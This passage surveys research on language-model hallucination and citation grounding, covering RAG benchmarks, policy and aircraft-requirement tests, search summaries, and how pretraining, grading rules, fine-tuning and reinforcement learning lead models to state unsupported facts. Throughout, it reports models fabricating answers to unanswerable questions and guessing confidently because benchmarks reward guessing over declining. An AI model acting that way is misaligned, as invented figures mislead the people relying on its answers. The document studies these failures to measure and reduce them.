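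Some questions ask for a fact from a single document, and others require the model to count, compare or combine facts from several. Trap questions ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents or about a detail that a particular document omits. For the pump manual, "What is the torque for titanium housings?" would be a trap question. The model should reply that the documents don't give this information. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which the model makes up an answer.

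The models received the documents directly in their input, which was 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long. Roig ran each test eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The table shows some of the models, with the lowest fabrication rate each reached at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
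|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model made up answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. At 200,000 tokens, every model did so more than 10% of the time, but Roig tested only 11 models at that length, and GLM 4.5 was not one of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Roig did not test any that are available only through a company's own service.

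These are best-case figures, since users don't normally know which temperature suits their model. A temperature of zero, which people often recommend for factual work, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47% of the combinations of model, input length and hardware.

A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still invent facts that the documents don't contain. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, so they would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions. But on the trap questions, which the documents don't answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 50% of the time.

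How often users see a fabricated answer also depends on what share of their questions the documents can't answer. A system that fabricates answers to 25% of unanswerable questions would do so for 2.5% of all questions if one in ten were unanswerable, and for 10% if four in ten were.

The higher share is realistic for some collections. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) tested a RAG system on 339 questions people had asked about companies' privacy policies. The system declined to answer 143 of them, or 42%, because its search step did not find enough evidence.

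### Questions that the knowledge base cannot answer

Evaluators can also create unanswerable questions from real documents by removing the answers. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) does this with Singapore government information on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. A language model split the texts into facts and wrote a question and answer from each one. A filter then removed pairs that were too similar to others. The resulting benchmark, PolicyBench, has 331 questions.

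For each question, the program removes the matching pair and gives the model material from the rest of the collection. The model should decline, because no remaining pair is supposed to contain the answer. Foo and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with several prompts and ways of choosing the material. A second model graded the answers as correct, partly correct or mostly wrong. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

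| Prompt | Material provided | Declined | Answers at least partly correct | Questions answered mostly wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources | None | 1.8% | 24.0% | 75% |
| Cite sources | Five retrieved pairs | 40.2% | 29.8% | 42% |
| Use only the material | All remaining pairs | 49.2% | 25.0% | 38% |
| Use only the material | Five retrieved pairs | 60.7% | 33.1% | 26% |

With five retrieved pairs, the stricter prompt reduced the share of questions with a mostly wrong answer from 42% to 26%. That is a large improvement for a change of wording, but being mostly wrong on about a quarter of questions about missing rules is still too often for immigration advice.

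GPT-4o declined to answer less often when it received the whole remaining collection than when it received five pairs, possibly because a larger collection contains more rules that resemble the missing one. Similarly, a technician who asks about a pump that the manual doesn't cover could get the torque for a similar pump.

Foo and colleagues also had Gemini check the answers using web search, without showing it the reference answers. Gemini rated 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual. A system that sent its doubtful answers to such a checker would still let most of the bad ones through.

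### Industrial rules and aircraft requirements

In some technical documents, whether an answer is right depends on one word. In *Shall be machined*, Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues studied an energy company's internal rules, where "shall" marks a strict requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. One rule states that all surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall be machined". If a worker asks what they *should* do with forged piston surfaces, a model may reply that the surfaces "should be machined". Under the company's definitions, this answer presents a requirement as a recommendation, though most readers would accept it.

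The team, from the University of Bergen and the energy company Equinor, wrote 60 test questions of this kind. Each comes with the relevant passage, a strictly correct answer, and a near miss that a careless reader would accept. Some near misses change an obligation to a recommendation or the reverse. Others leave out an item from a required list or a condition, such as that contractors must complete a hazard assessment before they start work.

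The paper shows GPT-5-nano's answers to one question under eight versions of the prompt. The passage requires engineers to sign a leak recovery protocol, and the question asks what they "should" do after repairing a leak. Six of the eight answers used "should", even when the prompt included the company's definitions. The other two used "must", and both came from prompts that told the model to prefer the stricter action and also stated that "shall" is stricter than "should".

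These experiments mainly measure the model's own confidence, from 0 to 100, so the results don't show what share of answers were correct or supported. Confidence was also a poor warning sign of errors. GPT-4.1-nano mostly rated its confidence between 80 and 100 when it had the passage, although it too wrote "should be machined". A judge that checks only the general meaning would probably also accept that answer.

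In aircraft software, the answer to one question may be spread across several linked requirements. Engineers use "traceability" to mean the links from each requirement to the higher-level need it serves and the tests that verify it. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) tested five RAG designs on 296 questions about such links. A language model generated the 1,132 requirements in the style of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, so real projects may be messier.

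GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and cited requirements by their identifiers. A program compared the cited identifiers with the correct ones and calculated an F1 score between 0 and 1. The table shows three of the designs, by the number of links a question involves.

| Design | One link | Two links | Three or more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.757 | 0.712 | 0.089 |
| Search, then follow links automatically | 0.751 | 0.720 | 0.172 |
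| Repeated search, with a tool for following links | 0.566 | 0.415 | 0.219 |

All three designs did badly on the longest chains, which engineers would find the most tedious to check by hand. An average over all the questions would hide these poor results.

Measured citation accuracy also depends on whether the evaluator scores the requirements retrieved for the model or the ones its answer cites. The design that follows links automatically gave the model about 15 requirements per question, of which 12% were relevant. The model cited about five of them, and 48% of its citations were correct. Akarsu and colleagues argue that some earlier comparisons scored the retrieved list as if it were the answer's citations, which makes this design look like the worst when it is among the best.

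#### The same judge on different days

Akarsu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 judge whether whole answers were faithful to the retrieved text. The two models' judgments often differed. On 600 answers to general questions based on Wikipedia, GPT-4.1 rated 88% faithful and GPT-5.4 rated 47% faithful.

The judges were also inconsistent over time. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 answers about aircraft requirements twice on one day, its verdicts matched 88% of the time. Eleven weeks later, its verdicts matched the earlier ones only 56% of the time. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched its earlier ones about half the time, which is no better than chance, and its acceptance rate had risen by 41 percentage points.

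The answers and the source text had not changed, and the paper lists a fixed version of each model, so the cause is unclear. A company that used a judge like this to monitor its RAG system could see a large improvement that the system did not cause. Rescoring the same old answers at each measurement would reveal the drift in the judge's scores.

### Citations from memory and citations to a place on the page

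Some professional users ask a model for references without giving it any documents. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, tested this in life-cycle assessment (LCA), which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. They gave 22 tasks to 11 models with no search step, and 17 practitioners wrote 168 reviews of the responses.

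The experts judged that 37% of the responses contained inaccurate or misleading information. The rates for individual models ranged from 25% to 62.5%. One error was enough for a response to fail, and reviewers sometimes objected to the explanation or formatting of an accurate answer. The paper's discussion gives a lower figure for factual errors, about one answer in five.

For tasks that asked for references, reviewers marked each citation as correct and relevant, nonexistent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to access. The paper reports "hallucination rates" of up to 40% and prints this formula for the score on one question:

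hallucination score = correct citations ÷ citations given

The formula as printed would give a model with perfect citations a hallucination score of 100%. The text treats high rates as bad, so the intended score is probably 1 minus this fraction. Even then, the score would count irrelevant or inaccessible citations as well as invented ones. Suppose a model gives ten citations, of which six are correct, two don't exist, one is irrelevant and one is behind a paywall. The printed formula gives 60% and the reversed one gives 40%, but only 20% of the citations are invented.

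Reviewers found no hallucinated citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova or OpenAI models. The samples were small, so Donaldson and colleagues conclude only that the true rates are probably below about 10%. A RAG system can largely rule out nonexistent references by checking each one against its search results, as Bloomberg's EvidenT does.

A citation to a long document may not help the reader much, even if the document is real. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a model to mark the paragraph, table or image that supports its answer. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. About 30% of the essential evidence is in tables, images or equations.

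An automated process identified the essential evidence by hiding one item at a time from a model. If the model could no longer answer correctly, the hidden item counted as essential. The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives credit only when both the answer and the marked region are correct. These are the overall results for five of the 20 models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Answer score | Essential evidence marked | Answer and region both correct |
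|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus had almost the same answer score, but GPT-5.4 scored more than three times as high when the source region each model cited also had to be correct. Someone checking a torque value would save far more time with GPT-5.4's citations.

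The answer score is an average of grades from 0 to 5, so it includes partial credit, while the combined score is all or nothing. The gap between them therefore isn't exactly the share of correct answers with wrong citations. The combined score also can't require a model to mark every essential item, because it is higher than the share of evidence marked.

In some of the failures, the model may have relied on the right table but given poor coordinates for it. A text citation such as "page 12, torque table" would avoid that problem.

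### Search summaries and general leaderboards

Much larger samples exist for everyday questions. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results and cite web pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 summaries. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the summaries into claims and compare the claims with the text of the cited pages.

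| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| The pages conflict about it | 1.4% |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three rows as unsupported, which comes to 11.0% of claims. The true figure may be lower, because their program did not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote the summary and when the program read the page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the same feature on health questions, quotes the 11% figure without the lower estimate.

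The second row of the table uses a quite lenient standard of support. One accepted claim gives 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony, but the page that mentions 10:30 is about the 2025 ceremony. A workshop equivalent would be accepting a torque value from the previous edition of a manual. If only direct support counted, 15.4% of the claims would fail.

Two people checked 100 of the verdicts, 20 from each row, and agreed with 98 of them. They also found that the splitter missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of summaries, so the ratio leaves out a fair amount of what users read. More than a third of the summaries were about sports, and only 86 were in the technology category.

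*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a test called Grounding, in which a model answers a request using a document supplied with the request. As Google DeepMind (2024) described the first version, several judges reject responses that don't properly address the request. The remaining responses pass only if the document fully supports them. The score is the average across the judges.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, with margins of error of two to three points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had the highest overall score on the wider set of FACTS tests. The developers of these models have all since released newer ones.

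### Which rates can be compared

The results above use different units and different source sets.

| Study | Source set | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | All the documents in the input | Trap question | 1% to 78% fabricated at 32,000 tokens |
| Foo and colleagues | Policy information with the answer removed | Unanswerable question | 39% to 98% answered |
| Akarsu and colleagues | Retrieved passages from Wikipedia | Whole answer | 47% or 88% faithful, depending on the judge |
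| Donaldson and colleagues | None; experts judged accuracy | Whole response | 37% inaccurate or misleading |
| Ma and colleagues | Regions of PDF pages | Answer with its marked region | 6% to 76% correct |
| Xu and colleagues | Text of the cited web pages | Claim | 89% supported |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Supplied document | Whole response | 62% to 74% for the four models above |

Only Xu and colleagues' figure is a traceable-fact ratio. The closest measure comes from the Canadian legal study, where the retrieved documents supported 71% to 77% of the claims. The two studies used different judges and split answers differently, and questions about court precedents are usually harder than questions about football matches, so their results don't show that Google's summaries are more reliable than legal RAG systems.

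The share of answers that are fully supported is normally lower than the share of claims that are supported, even in the same text. In Xu and colleagues' data, the cited pages supported 89% of the claims but every claim in only 42% of the summaries. GPT-5's 69.6% on FACTS, which scores whole responses, therefore does not show that it makes more unsupported claims than Google's summaries. If each response had 12 claims and each claim had an independent 97% chance of support, about 69% of the responses would be fully supported.

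Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same summaries. The summaries averaged 13 claims each, so if the unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22% of summaries would have none, rather than 42%.

Roig and PolicyBench both count answers to questions that a model should decline, but their rates are hard to compare. Roig's trap questions are about invented entities or missing details, so a specific answer has no basis. PolicyBench's questions are about real rules, which GPT-4o may have learned in training, and some of GPT-4o's answers were correct. The 37% error rate in life-cycle assessment differs from both because it measures errors on ordinary tasks, and the models had no documents to follow.

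Comparisons within one test are safer, because every model gets the same questions and scoring. GLM 4.5 fabricated less than Llama 3.1 70B on Roig's documents, and the stricter prompt made GPT-4o decline more often on PolicyBench. But such results may not carry over to another set of documents, even with the same method. In Roig's earlier and smaller RIKER study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, a model listed as Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated answers to 40.9% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens, which made it a poor choice. In the later study, the corresponding figure was 7.0%, which made it one of the best.

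## How training leads models to state unsupported facts

In Roig's tests, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts in documents but differed widely in how often they made facts up, and training is a likely reason. Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. During fine-tuning, it learns from chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each stage can lead to unsupported statements, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

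### Pretraining and facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead models to produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement, whether or not a document supports it.

The argument starts with sorting statements into true and false, which is in a sense easier than writing them. Suppose true statements from the training text are mixed with an equal number of random false ones. A pretrained model can sort them because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as true if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and as false otherwise.

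A model that sorts badly must also write false statements:

1. Suppose the model puts some true statements below the threshold, and these make up 10% of the mix.
2. True statements are only half of the mix, so the misplaced ones make up 20% of the training text.
3. Pretraining teaches the model to match its training text, so about 20% of what it writes should also fall below the threshold.
4. The true statements below the threshold are few, and each has a very low probability. Together they account for only a small part of that 20%, so the rest must be false.

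The general result is:

share of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is about 0.5%. With a sorting error of 10%, at least 19.5% of the model's answers would be false if δ were zero.

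Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because nothing else about a person reveals the date. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error from the *singleton rate*, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of training statements. The method comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample appear only once, about 20% of future items will probably be new. A model whose training text mentions many birthdays only once will therefore be asked about many birthdays that were not in the text.

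Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20%. The full formula subtracts 2/364, a term that shrinks as the number of statements *N* grows, and δ:

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

At least 18% of the pretrained model's answers about birthdays would be false if δ were zero. With only one million statements, the same calculation gives about 8%, so the singleton rate is a good estimate only for very large collections. The model could still get the one-off facts right by memorising them all. Their number only indicates how many other facts are missing.

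Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a similar bound for a simpler setting without questions or "I don't know" answers. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the rate in some cases, but it also made the model less well calibrated. These results support the mathematics under controlled conditions, but they don't show how many of a commercial chatbot's errors come from rare facts.

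A torque value is less arbitrary than a birthday because larger bolts generally need more torque, so a model can learn a plausible range from other manuals. But it can't infer from them which value this manufacturer chose for stainless housings. If that value appeared in only one training document or none, a pretrained model would tend to produce a figure that merely looks right.

The proof applies only to models that stay well calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it imitates its training text badly. Later training can move a model away from that text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore, in principle, remove many of these errors.

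Rare facts are only one source of error. Models can also repeat mistakes in their training text, and some store even common facts unreliably. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the paper in the journal *Nature*, discusses references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as publication lists and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, but models have still invented many references. The revised paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

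### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also propose a reason that false statements survive later training. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, and the tenth gave refusals only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up favouring models that guess.

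The *Nature* version includes results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models answered without documents.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always give its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56 points, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right.

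A second experiment tested a simple way to reduce guessing. A model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and declined to respond if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
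| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many wrong answers from all four models, but each would drop on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy. The *Nature* version therefore proposes that test questions state how much credit a refusal earns. If a refusal earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. Without the check, the models still answered too readily. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

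*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives grading a smaller role. It agrees that grading rewards guessing, but describes this as amplifying errors that fundamental limits and flawed data already guarantee. OpenAI argues on its research web page *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The company accepts that no model will answer every question correctly. For a mechanic with a manual, a model being able to decline matters more than it answering every question, because the mechanic can still look up the page after a refusal.

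A bigger weakness is that these experiments tested finished models. Nobody trained otherwise identical models under two grading rules, so the results show that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much it shaped any particular model. GPT-5-mini is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini. The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test with a stated penalty is less like ordinary use.

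Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search step misses the page about stainless housings, a guess of 60 Nm would still earn full marks, while saying that the retrieved pages don't give the value would earn none. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about RAG systems in general.

### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

A company might fine-tune a model on its own manuals, hoping it will learn their contents. Gekhman and colleagues studied a risk of this approach in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to a summary by Kalai and colleagues, simple fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them. A developer who tested the model only early in fine-tuning could therefore miss the later increase.

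One plausible explanation is that such examples teach a model to answer confidently without the relevant knowledge. If a model can't yet connect a pump with its torque value, an example that gives the value teaches it that fact, but may also teach it to produce a number whenever someone asks about torque. The rise in hallucinations alone doesn't prove this explanation.

Later studies, including one by Kang and colleagues in 2025, have also found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar material can increase hallucination. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026), this work suggested that developers should train a model on its own responses instead of reference facts it may not know. Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments complicate this advice, because a model's responses can also contain false statements, which further training may reinforce.

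### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them with a reward that depends only on the final answer, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This works well for mathematics and code, but it doesn't directly reward true statements in the reasoning or good citations.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, each with one model that had gone through extensive reasoning training and one that had not. The reasoning models had much higher error rates on three tests of hallucination. Two of the tests measured whether models' written answers were truthful. The third asked models to pick the correct answer from two candidates, so it measured wrong choices rather than invented statements.

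The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was fine-tuned on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, but the models fine-tuned on its text had not. The effect could therefore come from long reasoning of any kind, or from other differences between the models.

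Li and Ng also read 200 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V3, the model without reasoning training, chose the right one. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in the reasoning. But the sample included only R1's failures, so it couldn't show how often reasoning prevented a mistake. Kalai and colleagues give an example where reasoning helped. In ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas R1 reliably counts letters by spelling out the word.

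Li and Ng suspect that answer-only rewards are to blame, and they give three theoretical reasons:

- **Noisy updates.** When a model rarely finds the right answer, most attempts teach it nothing. If its chance of success is *p*, the variance of the training signal relative to the square of its average is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. This is 1 when *p* is 50% and 99 when *p* is 1%.
- **Exploration.** The model has to keep trying different answers to find one that earns a reward, so it also produces more false ones.
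- **Confident errors.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so the reward never pushes it towards a better one.

These arguments show why learning might be unstable or stall, but they don't by themselves explain why a model would end up with more false beliefs than it started with. As a remedy, Li and Ng propose adding a reward for reasoning sentences that the supplied evidence entails.

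#### False statements in successful attempts

Atmakuru and Goyal tested the effect of reinforcement learning more directly by training models and tracking individual false statements. Their paper illustrates the problem with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. While reasoning, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both statements. The final answer is still right, so the entire text, including the false statements, earns a reward.

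The experiment used six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Some training questions were about stories and articles whose text the models had learned in earlier training, and others were general trivia.

1. Each model trained on 3,609 questions from one of the two sets, with several attempts at each question.
2. GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from the reasoning in a correct attempt.
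3. It turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, with three other plausible but wrong options.
4. Atmakuru and Goyal compared how often the model chose the false statement before the reward and at later points in training.

After training, the models chose the rewarded false statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The effect appeared in all six models on both sets of questions, with increases of 3.2 to 6.9 points.

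Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On the trivia questions, the average effect with a correction was within 0.1 points of the average effect without one. A second round of training didn't generally make the models forget the statements either. False statements were common, appearing in 27% to 55% of the reasoning sentences, depending on the model and the questions.

The training also made the models less willing to reject false options. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options and became the right choice, the models picked it 7.2 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before. This is more direct evidence that rewards can discourage abstention than the benchmark argument is, though choosing "None of the above" is not quite the same as declining to answer an open question.

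The effect was usually stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from the training method, GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt's weight is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has a weight of 1. If only one is correct, its weight is about 2.6, so training reinforces any false statements in it much more strongly.

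Every statement listed in the test was false, so the main result shows that models came to prefer one false statement over others. It doesn't show how often they would write that statement in an ordinary answer. However, the probability of generating the rewarded statements also rose sharply after the update, so the effect doesn't come only from the multiple-choice format. A comparison with false statements from unsuccessful attempts at the same questions would better isolate the role of the reward. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would repeat a memorised falsehood when a document in its input gives the correct value.

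### When parametric knowledge overrides the document

Retrieval would make many of these errors harmless if models always followed the retrieved text. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow a document when it describes something unusual. They asked ten models to draw formal diagrams of four business processes, including a sales order and an internal audit.

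Each process came in a standard version and two altered ones. The *reversed* version ran backwards, so the sales order began with a confirmation to the customer and ended with the customer's first inquiry. The *shuffled* version kept the structure but moved the activities to random places in it. Models received either a written description or a log of events, along with a list of the activity names to use. Some prompts also included an instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely fully on the input.

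Kourani and colleagues counted a clear override when a model received an altered version of a standard process but produced a diagram closest to the standard one. Each condition had 80 opportunities for an override.

| Input | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 overrides | 13 overrides |
| Event log | 20 overrides | 10 overrides |

The strict prompt, which added one instruction, cut the number of overrides by about half. Good performance on standard descriptions did not guarantee good performance on altered ones. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best similarity score on standard descriptions, 0.80 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.33 on reversed descriptions and 0.11 on shuffled ones. Model size made no clear difference, and o4-mini, one of the smaller models, did best overall on the written descriptions.

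A reversed sales process makes little sense, so a person might also suspect a mistake in the document. This makes the test harder than answering from most real manuals. But manuals do depart from common practice for good reasons, and those departures are often what a technician most needs to know. If most pumps in a model's training data use 85 Nm for M12 bolts, the value it is most likely to get wrong is the 60 Nm specified for stainless housings, which it may replace with 85 Nm.

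The traceable-fact ratio can miss this kind of error because all the activity names came from the input and splitting a procedure into claims can lose the order of its steps.

#### Correct and wrong passages

A model can also rely too heavily on a document. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested small models with no passage, with a passage supporting the correct answer, and with a passage contradicting it. They also developed TRACE, a fine-tuning method meant to teach a model when to rely on a passage and when to use its parametric knowledge.

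To prepare the training data, the target model first answers each question without a passage. It then debates the question with the passage provided, while a stronger model criticises its answers and a third model decides when to stop. A label on each example records whether parametric knowledge, the passage or both support the correct answer. Fine-tuning makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong answers from the debate less likely. The debate happens only during data preparation, so it doesn't slow down the finished model.

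The table shows the share of simple factual questions that each version answered correctly. An answer had to match the reference exactly.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct passage | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passage | Llama 3.1 8B, correct passage | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 31.7% | 32.3% | 39.9% | 42.7% |
| Passage added, no fine-tuning | 74.4% | 11.3% | 76.4% | 24.9% |
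| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 22.0% | 73.8% | 35.9% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 91.9% | 44.9% |

The models received no passage in the first row. The scores in that row differ slightly between columns, probably because the two sets of questions are not identical.

Before fine-tuning, a correct passage more than doubled Qwen's score, and a wrong one cut it by about two thirds. TRACE improved both results. With a wrong passage, the models then scored slightly above their scores with no passage, but they still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly.

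Some of the improvement comes from better-formed answers. Models fine-tuned for such conflicts sometimes stopped early and wrote "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States". TRACE includes a separate term that discourages this. Removing it lowered Qwen's score with a wrong passage from 37.5% to 32.1%.

The two studies reward opposite behaviour. Kourani and colleagues count a model as wrong if it follows common practice instead of the document, while Huang and colleagues count it as wrong if it follows a passage that contradicts the known answer. A correct answer that contradicts a misleading passage is untraceable, so TRACE could raise accuracy while lowering the traceable-fact ratio.

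The better behaviour depends on the collection. A system that searches the open web needs some resistance to bad pages. An assistant for aircraft maintenance should normally follow the approved manual, and report a suspicious value instead of silently replacing it. TRACE doesn't train models to do this. Its training data leave out questions that neither the passage nor the model's parametric knowledge can answer, so the model learns to always give an answer.

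### Finding the cause of an untraceable claim

A low ratio doesn't show which of these problems an answer has. An untraceable claim could come from recall, a guess or a misreading, and the model may have had to recall or guess because the search failed. Before looking for a cause, an evaluator should read the source and check the verdict, since the judge may have missed the support, as often happened in the Canadian legal study.

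Suppose the model answers 70 Nm for the stainless pump instead of 60 Nm. The evaluator can ask the question again under different conditions and compare the results. The table shows the expected results for each cause.

| Likely cause | Right page retrieved at first? | No documents | Right page supplied | Value on the page changed from 60 to 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search failed, and the model recalled a figure | No | Usually 70 | 60 | 52 |
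| Search failed, and the model guessed | No | Different figures each time | 60 | 52 |
| Recall overrode the page | Yes | Usually 70 | Still 70 | Still 70 |
| Model read the wrong row of a table | Yes | Another figure, or a refusal | Still 70 | Still 70 |

The last two rows differ only in the test without documents. The evaluator can separate them more clearly by also changing the neighbouring row that contains 70. If the answer changes too, the model was reading that row. Rewriting the table as plain sentences is another test, because it should help a model that misread the layout but not one that answered without using the page.

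Models can give different answers to the same question, so each condition needs several attempts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, which suggests guessing. A consistent answer is harder to interpret because it may reflect either a true fact from training or a false statement that training has reinforced, as in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments.

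The altered value should also be believable. If the evaluator changed 60 Nm to 6,000 Nm, a model might reject the page even though it would have followed a realistic figure. Kourani and colleagues' reversed processes may have had a similar effect.

The same comparisons can narrow down why a whole system fails. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen without fine-tuning failed about 26% of the simple questions even with a correct passage. Search can't have caused those failures because the evidence was already in the input, though some of them may be formatting problems rather than false answers. An evaluator should use the same questions in each condition and compare the results question by question, because an average can stay the same while different questions fail.

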